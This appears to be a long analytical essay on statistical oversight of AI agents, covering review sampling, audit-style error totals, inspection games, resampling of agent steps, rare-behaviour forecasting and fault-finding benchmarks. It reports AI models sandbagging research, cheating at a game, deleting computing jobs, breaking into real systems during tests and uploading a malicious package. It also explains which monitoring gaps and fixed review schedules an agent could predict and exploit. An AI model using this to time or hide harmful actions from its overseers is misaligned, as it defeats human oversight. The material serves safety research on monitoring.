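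Plutonium is also a fixed physical quantity. A thief can choose when and how to take it, but every missing kilogram lowers the measured stock by a kilogram, so the running total is an unbiased estimate of the loss. Suspicion isn't tied to harm in this way. If an agent does safety research slightly worse than it could, and the monitor rates each step as ordinary, δ is zero and the only alarms will be false ones.

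Some agent work involves quantities that must balance. The billing company can recalculate a month's invoices with independent, checked code and compare the totals with what the agent's program charged. A rounding error of a cent on each invoice would appear as a difference between the totals, even if a monitor found nothing suspicious. Where such a comparison is possible, the difference is a better input to a CUSUM than any suspicion score. No comparable check exists for a research idea that the agent chose not to pursue.

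Avenhaus and colleagues also assumed that the plant operator had not falsified the data, and noted that real safeguards would need to verify them. The equivalent for an agent is a log it cannot edit, although such a log can still contain misleading explanations. Someone also has to investigate when the alarm sounds, and in 1985 nuclear inspectors had no generally accepted procedure for doing so. An agent's overseers at least know which steps to read first, but if the sum rose slowly, there may be several hundred such steps.

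## How should a limited number of reviews be spent?

An alarm that flags several hundred steps is of limited use to an engineer who has time to read only 20. Even without an alarm, most overseers don't have time to review every action, so they have to decide which actions to review, how carefully, and whether to do so before or after an action takes effect.

### Random review

The simplest policy is to pick actions at random. Let q be the share of actions that the company reviews, and d the probability that a reviewer who looks at a bad action recognises it as bad. Each bad action then has a probability qd of getting caught. If these chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one of m bad actions is

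1 − (1 − qd)ᵐ

The billing company's engineer reads 5% of the steps. A realistic d might be 0.8 for a payment to an unknown account and 0.02 for a line of code that drops fractions of a cent.

| Bad actions | Caught at least once, d = 0.8 | Caught at least once, d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34% | 1% |
| 100 | 98% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% |

Repetition helps the reviewer only if they can recognise a single action as wrong. On average, the agent has taken 1/(qd) bad actions by the time the engineer catches one, which is 25 with the higher d and 1,000 with the lower. If each bad action costs $400, the company loses $10,000 in the first case and $400,000 in the second, and the second loss is four times what it can absorb in a year.

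Since only the product qd matters, a few thorough reviews can work better than many quick ones. Suppose the engineer can skim a step in two minutes with a d of 0.02, or spend 20 minutes recalculating an invoice by hand with a d of 0.8. Skimming covers ten times as many steps, but each full check is 40 times as likely to expose the error, so an hour of full checks is as likely to catch it as four hours of skimming.

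The formula overestimates the chance of detection when a reviewer misses every bad action for the same reason. Suppose four in five engineers know the rounding rule and notice every breach, while the rest notice none. The average d is still 0.8, but if one engineer does all the reviews, the chance of catching the error can't exceed 80%, however often the agent repeats it. Rotating the reviewers mostly solves this.

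The company could also use its 5% to read one run in twenty from start to finish. For the rounding error, this raises the chance of seeing all three relevant steps from about 1 in 9,300 to 5%. But if one run contains 100 recognisably bad steps and the others contain none, whole-run review has about a 5% chance of finding any of them, while scattered review has a 98% chance.

Anthropic's automatic monitor gets some of the benefit of both methods. Anthropic reported in February that the monitor sampled at least 10% of code edits and shell commands and also read the other actions in the same run as each sampled one, so it covered well over 10% of the work. If it samples 10% and reads everything up to each sampled action, it has an 89% chance of reading an edit that is followed by 20 more edits or commands. It has only a 10% chance of reading the last action in a run, but overseers could raise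 that to 100% by running the monitor once more whenever a run ends.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all actions were recognisably bad, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 reviews that find nothing wrong, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of actions are recognisably bad.

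If reviewers recognise only a fraction d of bad actions, the upper limit on the true rate of bad actions after n clean reviews is 3/(nd). If d is 0.8, the limit after 3,000 clean reviews is about 0.13%. If d is 0.02, the limit is 5%, so one action in twenty could be bad and the clean result would still be unsurprising.

Suppose the agent takes ten million actions. With a d of 0.8, 3,000 clean reviews make it unlikely that more than about 12,500 of those actions are bad. If each bad action can do at most a dollar of harm, the agent would need 100,000 of them to reach the company's limit, so the sample is strong evidence against this diffuse threat. It is almost no evidence against a single decisive act, which had a 0.03% chance of being in the sample. Reviewers would have to read 9.5 million actions to have a 95% chance of reading that one.

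Anthropic had to search even more material this year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against bioweapon requests did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, not counting those from red-teaming, in which people test a model's defences by attacking them. Anthropic found no concerning misuse in the 62.

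People can read 62 transcripts carefully, but the result depends on how much the classifier missed. A random check of the exchanges it passed would not settle this, because even if 3,000 sampled exchanges were all clean, there could still be about 133,000 bad ones. Anthropic argues that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. If that is right, the classifier had many chances to flag a dangerous user, and the result is much more reassuring.

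The same reasoning applies to tests of a monitor. Anthropic edited five real transcripts to include harmful actions, and its February monitor flagged all five. A monitor that misses 45% of such transcripts would still flag all five 5% of the time. In another test, the monitor flagged all 37 attack transcripts, which by the same 5% standard puts its miss rate for attacks of that kind below about 8%.

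### Reading the highest scores first

If a monitor has scored all the work, reviewers can start with the most suspicious items. Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a week, and one run contains sabotage. Honest runs have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sabotage raises that run's score by 3. The engineer has time to review 20 runs.

A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest runs and catches the bad one 75% of the time. It also produces about 100 false alarms a week, so at most one flag in a hundred is correct. An engineer who picks 20 of the flagged runs at random will read the bad one only 15% of the time. Reading the 20 highest-scoring runs instead raises this to 55%, because ranking uses the difference between a score of 2.4 and one of 4, which a yes-or-no flag discards. Picking 20 runs at random from all 10,000 would include the bad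 one 0.2% of the time.

This advantage disappears if the monitor cannot detect the harm. When sabotage leaves a run's score unchanged, reading the top 20 finds the bad run 0.2% of the time, no more often than reading 20 at random. When sabotage lowers the score by 1, making the run look slightly more ordinary than honest work, the chance falls to about 0.005%, and the engineer would do better to choose runs at random.

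Including a few random runs in the reviews therefore sacrifices little and helps guard against faults the monitor misses. If the engineer reads the 16 highest-scoring runs and four random ones, the chance of finding the sabotage in the original example falls only from 55% to 52%. After a year, the engineer will have read 208 random runs. If they are all clean, recognisable faults probably affect fewer than 1.4% of runs, including faults that the monitor never flags. The 832 high-scoring runs can't support an estimate like this, because they are not typical of the agent's work.

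At Anthropic, monitoring produces far more false alarms than people can review. In February, its monitor flagged around 10,000 items a week. Software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, then a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic reported that by April, the monitor that read both prompts and responses was flagging about 1% of the internal traffic it covered, and a second stage discarded 95% of those flags.

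Filters like these also discard real problems. When Anthropic added five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four of them. With only five cases, the true share of such attacks it would pass on could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. The second stage also failed to pass on two incidents flagged by the monitor, in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. This was probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to look for the routes to catastrophe in its risk report.

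False alarms also make people less careful. Claude Code usually asks users to approve shell commands that they have not already allowed. Anthropic found that this check seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suspects that users stop checking closely because they almost never find anything malicious. When reviewing the environments Anthropic uses to train models, staff also sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

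A company can measure d by mixing artificial attacks into the reviewers' ordinary work. One artificial attack in every 20 reviews would use 5% of the review budget and might also keep reviewers alert. GovAI recommends that companies publish how many of the artificial attacks that reach reviewers are escalated, the share of work they monitor in each setting, and the time between an attack and its detection. The figures are useful only if the artificial attacks resemble real ones.

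### How auditors add up small errors

Financial auditors plan for errors that matter only in total. They call an error material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its Practicalities* quotes a warning from the international standard ISA 320 that small errors can add up to a material one. An audit planned only to find errors that are material on their own would overlook this combined effect and leave no margin for undetected errors.

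Auditors therefore work to a stricter limit called performance materiality. IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), the international auditing standard ISA 320, defines it as an amount below materiality for the accounts as a whole. Auditors set it low enough that uncorrected and undetected errors together are unlikely to exceed materiality. The billing company, which can absorb $100,000, might plan its reviews around a limit of $70,000 and keep the rest as a margin.

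Auditors also keep a list of the small errors they find. *Auditing Standard 14* from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of listed companies in the United States, lets them leave out only "clearly trivial" errors, which must be inconsequential even when added together. A one-cent overcharge fails this test if the same program issues ten million invoices.

At the end of an audit, auditors judge the list of uncorrected errors as a whole. AUASB's Australian counterpart of the international standard ISA 450 requires them to check first that their materiality limit still suits the company's actual results, and then to decide whether the errors are material individually or in aggregate. PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* has a similar rule and requires auditors to consider the nature of the errors as well as their size. An agent's overseers have good reason to consider both too, since an edit that loosens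 a test may do no harm today and hide large losses later.

Reviewers of agents often do the opposite, approving a slightly flawed step and forgetting about it. Suppose the billing engineer reviews a random 5% of steps, recognises 80% of the errors in them, and finds three errors of $100 each. Dividing three by qd, which is 0.04 here, gives an estimated 75 errors, or $7,500. With only three errors to extrapolate from, the 95% upper limit is much higher, at about $19,400. Even that is well within the company's limit, but if the engineer only refunded the three customers, the company would have corrected $300 of an estimated $7,500.

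This works because the company can express billing errors in dollars. Reviewers of safety research could keep a similar list of weak experiments and unexplained failures, but they would have no common unit for adding them up.

### Reviews that an agent cannot predict

Auditors and inspectors must also consider that someone may be trying to avoid them. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, model how an inspector with few inspections should use them against an opponent who chooses when to break the rules.

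If the engineer reviews 5% of the work by checking every twentieth step, a model that works this out can do harm at any other step without risk. If every step instead has its own 5% chance of review, no step is safer for the model than another. These chances should not depend on earlier reviews. An engineer who always stopped after exactly 20 reviews would leave the rest of the run unwatched, and an agent that could see the reviews happening would know it. With independent chances, the number of reviews varies from run to run, usually between 11 and 29.

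Giving every step an equal chance of review is a poor choice when some steps can do much more harm than others. Suppose the 400-step run includes ten steps that could each lose $200,000, 30 that could each lose $40,000, and 360 that could each lose $1,000. The engineer checks 20 steps before they take effect and recognises any harm in them. The agent knows the review policy but not which steps the engineer will pick, and it attempts harm once, where the expected loss is greatest.

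| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Give every step a 5% chance of review | $190,000 |
| Always check the ten most dangerous steps and the same ten of the next 30 | $40,000 |
| Check each of the ten with probability 87.5% and each of the 30 with probability 37.5% | $25,000 |

The last policy is the best available. It makes the $200,000 steps and the $40,000 steps equally attractive to the agent, so moving reviews from either group to the other would only make the less-reviewed group a better target. It leaves the 360 minor steps unchecked, which would be a mistake if the agent could do harm at many of them. Reviewing a few of those steps at random afterward would cover that risk.

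If the engineer recognises only 80% of the harmful steps they review, better scheduling can't bring the expected loss below $40,000 with one review per step. Even if they review every harmful step, they miss one in five on average, and each miss results in a $200,000 loss.

Inspections can also deter violations. If an opponent gains G from getting away with a violation and loses C when caught, the violation stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + C). This threshold is 50% when G and C are equal, and 5% when C is 19 times G. The result is hard to apply to an AI model, because nobody knows what would count as a loss for it or whether a possible loss would affect its behavior. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, so reviewers should look for those where they are most frequent and do the most harm.

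Anthropic acknowledged in April that its monitoring missed some agent activity in ways a model could predict if it knew enough about its situation. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these gaps, so it treated them much like a fixed reduction in the monitor's detection rate. This treats predictable gaps as random, which is reasonable only as long as the model does not know where they are.

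### Checking before or after an action

Anthropic relies on reviewing actions afterwards when it can reverse the consequences, or when the damage is small compared with the value of catching a misbehaving model. It says this is unsuitable for actions that nobody can recover from.

Part of Anthropic's case for later review is that a model that attacked once would probably attack again. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with the same independent probability. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when that probability is 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% for large n. Anthropic concludes that the model is more likely to attack never or at least twice than exactly once.

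That conclusion is correct, but it provides less support than it seems to, because the remaining 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack at all. Among cases with at least one attack, 58% have exactly one. Repetition becomes likely only if the model is more inclined to attack. With three attacks expected on average, only 16% of cases with an attack have just one. Anthropic also excludes attacks that change the model's weights or instructions to discourage further attacks. Repeated attempts are a reason to trust later review against a persistently hostile model, but much less of a reason to trust it against one that rarely misbehaves.

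Later review also has to happen before the harm becomes permanent. If the company's bank can recall a payment only within two days, a weekly review is too slow for payments, though it may be fine for invoices that the company can refund at any time. Reviewers also need a record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted many computing jobs while working outside Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

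Sampling after the fact is weakest against rare, serious acts. According to the same commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in a category of traffic of which the monitor sampled 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor would have about a 2% chance of sampling at least one request from a break-in that took ten. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its internal tests that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

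If a monitor checked every step in advance and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, it would interrupt nearly every honest 400-step run. But only irreversible steps need a check in advance, and Anthropic's estimate for agents in general would suggest that the billing agent takes about three of them per run. If the same monitor checked only those three, it would interrupt about one honest run in 33. An engineer who checked all three would have 17 reviews left for the rest of the run.

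The company can also turn an irreversible action into a reversible one by delaying it. If it holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, the agent can keep working while the engineer reviews the payment. The engineer should see both the payment request and where the account number came from. In the earlier example of a $2 million theft, the payment at step 398 looks routine unless someone also reads step 330, where the agent changed the account.

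A check made before an action runs can use only what has happened so far, so it is poorly suited to catching harm that builds up over many actions. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some cyberattacks consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. It has caught several attacks on customers only by looking across many requests over time. For the billing company, this means checking irreversible steps before they run and keeping logs long enough to compare this month's invoices with last month's.

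## What can be learned by running the same step again?

A log records what an agent did, but not how likely the agent was to do it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model with the same history may act differently next time. Overseers can estimate how likely an action was by resampling, which means running the step again from the same point. If the action comes up in x of k draws, its estimated probability is x/k.

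Developers can't remove the randomness just by setting the temperature to 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of one model on the same programming task at that setting. The runs matched for 93 tokens and then diverged. One searched the code more broadly and solved the task.

### What twenty draws can show

Suppose the billing agent has a 1% chance of switching off a check on payments at a given step. Twenty draws would miss this about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). But if the agent independently faces such a step 400 times, either in one long run or once in each of 400 runs, it would switch off the check at least once about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). Overseers would need about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the action in advance.

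If the agent has already switched off the check, the same 82% chance that no new draw repeats the action helps the overseers, because the action would then stand out. But 20 draws without the action show only, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 14%.

An unusual action may be harmless or even very good, so overseers need to estimate how often harmless work contains actions this rare. They also have to decide what counts as the same action, since two edits seldom match word for word. If the agent leaves the check alone in a rerun step but switches it off two steps later, rerunning only that step will make the action look rarer than it is.

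A single run can also make a model look better behaved than it usually is. In September 2026, Anthropic published a closer assessment of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. One internal research model stopped its attack immediately after realising that the systems were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in that run, it kept attacking in most of the continuations, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

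### A steady bias appears in every draw

Suppose the billing agent drops fractions of a cent in 95 of 100 draws. Resampling makes this look like the normal way to write the function, because it is normal for this agent. The draws estimate p, the agent's probability of making the error, but the bias is p − r, where r is the probability that an honest and competent programmer would make it. More draws from the agent can't reveal r, so overseers have to get it from another model, a person or a known answer. Here one comparison with the specification is enough, because it requires rounding to the nearest cent.

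*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, shows the difference between random and consistent failure. On an expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. The 0.80 run shows that Qwen can do much better than 0.10, but we can't tell from Doubao's scores alone whether the task was too hard for it or it was holding back.

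In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a consistency check performs when a model repeats the same error. They asked four models trivia and science questions and drew 15 extra answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all the draws gave the same wrong answer. One common check groups the answers by meaning and treats wide variation as a sign of error. Its score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The check scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between draws, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

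Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many, or slightly more, that repeated across runs. If agents follow the same pattern, resampling will miss a growing share of their mistakes as they improve.

A second model helps because its self-consistent errors are often different. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues also trained a probe on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answers. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding this probe to one on Qwen raised the score from 0.83 to 0.88. The gains were largest when the second model was bigger and from a different family. A copy of the agent would be a poor reference because it would probably share every consistent bias.

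Detecting a small bias takes many comparisons. If the agent chooses the worse of two designs 60% of the time and an honest reference does so 50% of the time, overseers need nearly 400 draws from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. These draws can come from different steps. If the agent has the same bias throughout a run, one draw from each model at each of 400 steps could be enough. Overseers should therefore spread their draws across the run to measure a diffuse bias, and take many draws at a single step only when looking for a rare action there.

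### Finding where a bias enters

Repeated draws can also show how an influence builds up. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each, they picked one piece of written reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

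Macar and colleagues cut the hinted reasoning off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. Each time, they gave the kept part to the same model without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The share that ended in the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they kept more sentences. The hint had influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. They conclude that it may be difficult to find a single lie in such reasoning.

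This is a small-scale diffuse bias, and it was visible only by comparison with the unhinted model. Overseers who suspect that a particular note in a shared file has influenced an agent could likewise remove the note, run the step again, and compare the draws. If the bias comes from the agent's training, there may be no version without it to compare with.

Sometimes one early action matters most. Gerson and Aditya, in a preliminary study of OpenAI's o3, had the model play a large version of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent. It could pay points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. They drew 20 continuations from just before each action and 20 from just after it. The difference in outcomes estimates the action's effect:

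effect of action i = E[outcome | actions up to i] − E[outcome | actions up to i − 1]

In a run that ended in cheating, o3's early attempt to read the opponent's source code had the largest effect. The attempt failed and gave o3 no useful information about the opponent, yet cheating became more likely afterwards. GPT-5 did not show this effect. Gerson and Aditya resampled only four runs, and with 20 draws on each side, an effect must be about 30 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. They describe their evidence as moderate.

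### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

Direct sampling is impractical for behaviour that occurs once in ten million uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from behaviour that is easier to measure. They first estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the model behaves well in almost every draw. They then use the most dangerous queries to estimate how much worse the worst query would be in a larger set.

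If p is the probability for a query, they convert it to the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest score among n queries often rises in a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line holds, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

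When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for such requests, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. They assumed later queries would resemble the test queries, so the forecasts do not cover an agent that moves to a new kind of work or a user who adapts to the model's refusals.

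Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

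To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, draw from the altered model, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. If half the draws are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than direct sampling, and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 draws. However, the estimate applies only to the exact request tested, and rewording a request raised one model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

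Angell and colleagues tested only single answers. The correction for a whole run is the product of the corrections for its steps, so small variations compound. If the logarithm of each step's correction varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs of 400 steps give about as much information as nine equally weighted runs.

Another approach reaches rare behaviour in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method keeps the prompts with the most extreme results, explores similar prompts, and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they generated the prompts artificially and warn that the probabilities do not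 estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also requires a way to rank results by severity. Answers can be ranked by length, but a payment to the wrong account may have no milder version to start from.

An event can still be possible when its estimated probability is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero, although the true probability was positive. One method that avoided zeros tended to overestimate, which may be the better error when missing a real risk would be catastrophic.

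### From test prompts to real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts from resampling with how models behaved after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

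For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, though they were more useful for the types of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million simulated ones (the chance is about 10%).

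### What resampling costs over a long run

Twenty draws at each of the billing agent's 400 steps add 8,000 steps, or 20 times the original computation. If overseers let each draw continue to the end of the run to see where it leads, the total is about 1.6 million steps, or 4,000 times the original. Because the method takes so much computation, Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to analysis afterwards than to monitoring in real time.

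Overseers can avoid most of this sampling by rerunning only selected steps. A hundred draws at each of the run's three irreversible steps would total only 300. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies a similar problem, using a few draws per prompt to decide which prompts deserve many more. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) ran 739 questions through a company's document search system ten times each, which was enough to find where answers began to diverge but too few to measure rare events precisely.

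To sample a proposed action again, overseers need only the text that the agent had seen. To see what the action would lead to, they also need to restore the environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) calls an environment forkable if, after a restore, the same actions lead to the same results with the same probabilities. A folder of code can meet this condition, but overseers can't undo a bank payment or an email that a customer has read.

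Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the results of such actions. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a model was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, its continuation was chosen only 11.6% of the time. But the original conversation helps less when the rerun takes a very different path, so the simulation may be least reliable for the unusual actions that overseers most want to understand.

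Every draw also depends on the steps before it. In the earlier example of the $2 million theft, the agent might choose the same real account in every draw from step 330, because the preceding steps lead to it. The rare choice could have come much earlier, and overseers would have to draw from earlier points to find it.

Anthropic's examination of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site showed how strongly context can steer a model. Fresh copies of the model, shown each tool result separately, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also inserted a reminder of the task's limits before some harmful actions. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when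 three of the model's own turns came between them.

Overseers therefore learn little about the rest of a run from many draws at one point. If half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between points, 100 draws at a single point give about as much information about the run's average as two independent observations. Ten draws at each of ten points give about as much as 18 independent observations.

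## How well do AI models find faults in long transcripts?

Adding up scores, ranking runs and choosing which steps to rerun all depend on a monitor whose scores rise when something is wrong. Engineers who debug agents have measured how well AI models can find the fault in a long run. They mostly study honest mistakes, which are plentiful and easier to label than sabotage.

### Naming the step that caused a failure

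*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test built from 184 logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents. A model has to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts chose these steps by reading the logs, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their choices. The best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

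*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the harder task of listing every error in a run, with its type and location. Its 148 runs contained 841 errors. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the type and location right.

Scores on Who&When have since risen a lot. *DeFA* (2026) reports a method that finds the exact faulty step in 52.7% of Who&When runs and 80.3% of runs in a larger successor, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting one controlled error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. This makes the cause of each failure clear, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one the agent made itself.

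Faults in long runs remain difficult to find. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, the *DeFA* method finds the exact faulty step only 17.2% of the time. In 2025, every method Zhang and colleagues tried scored close to zero on runs of 93 steps or more. Newer test sets have runs closer in length to the billing run. The failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 steps, seven times the Who&When average.

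*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could find naturally occurring mistakes in 1,423 runs. Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed runs in a computer terminal. The best score on biology data analysis was 63.2%, but those runs averaged only about 12 steps, compared with 28 and 35 for the other two kinds of run. The biology annotators also saw suggestions from an AI judge, which may have drawn their labels towards the models' answers.

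Newer models have since replaced these six, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But model size does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose models.

Differences in length probably matter less when runs are short. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear trend with length in the shorter Who&When logs, but models had great difficulty finding the exact faulty step in very long ones. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy fell on the longest quarter of runs, more for finding the first error than for judging individual steps. One version of Gemini lost relatively little accuracy when it could reason before answering.

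### What an exact-step score measures

Overseers rarely need to know the exact step where a run went wrong. On software-engineering runs, GPT-5.5 identified that step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps of it 48.7% of the time, which is close enough to show a reviewer where to start reading. Some near misses may only reflect different conventions for locating an error. *AgentAtlas* (2026) notes that some models pick the step where an error becomes visible, while the label marks the decision that caused it.

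The steps that follow an error also tend to look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plausible but wrong setting that leads to a series of error messages and failed retries. A monitor that scores each step separately will probably give the last retry the highest score. This is a problem for debugging, but less of one for an overseer who only needs an alarm, provided the harm can still be undone when the alarm comes.

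Other flaws in the tests make models look better or worse than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that simple rules, such as always naming the last step, score well on every benchmark it examined. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 45% of the failures in the hand-crafted part of Who&When, a content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written. That part contains all the long runs, so some of the low scores on them may come from crashes that were labeled as an agent's fault.

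Canale and Soulis (2026) score models without using labels in *ReplayRCA*. They show a model a failed run and let it replace one action. They then restore the environment to the moment before that action, carry out the replacement, and have the original agent finish the task five times. The model's score is the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when it repeats its original action from the same point.

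Canale and Soulis ran 13 recent models on 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. The scores ranged from 32 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51 for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 43 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 36. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When they instead scored the answers by agreement with the step that most other models chose, GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth place to first, which suggests that agreeing about where a run went wrong and knowing how to fix it are different skills.

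So recent models can often identify what would have made a failed run succeed. But these runs averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, whereas the average run in *TRAIL* had hundreds of thousands.

### Telling failed runs from sound ones

In most of these tests, the model is told from the start that the run failed. An overseer usually needs to predict failure during a run without exceeding a set number of false alarms, and *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro, for example, does not measure this ability.

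Rahman and colleagues did mix in runs without mistakes. They report precision (the share of flagged runs that really contained a mistake) and recall (the share of runs with a mistake that the model flagged). Together with the number of runs of each kind, these figures give the false alarm rates:

| Model | Kind of work | Flawed runs flagged | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software engineering | 82% | 55% |
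| GPT-5.5 | Computer terminal | 98% | about 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Biology data analysis | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software engineering | 32% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer terminal | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Biology data analysis | 58% | 0% |

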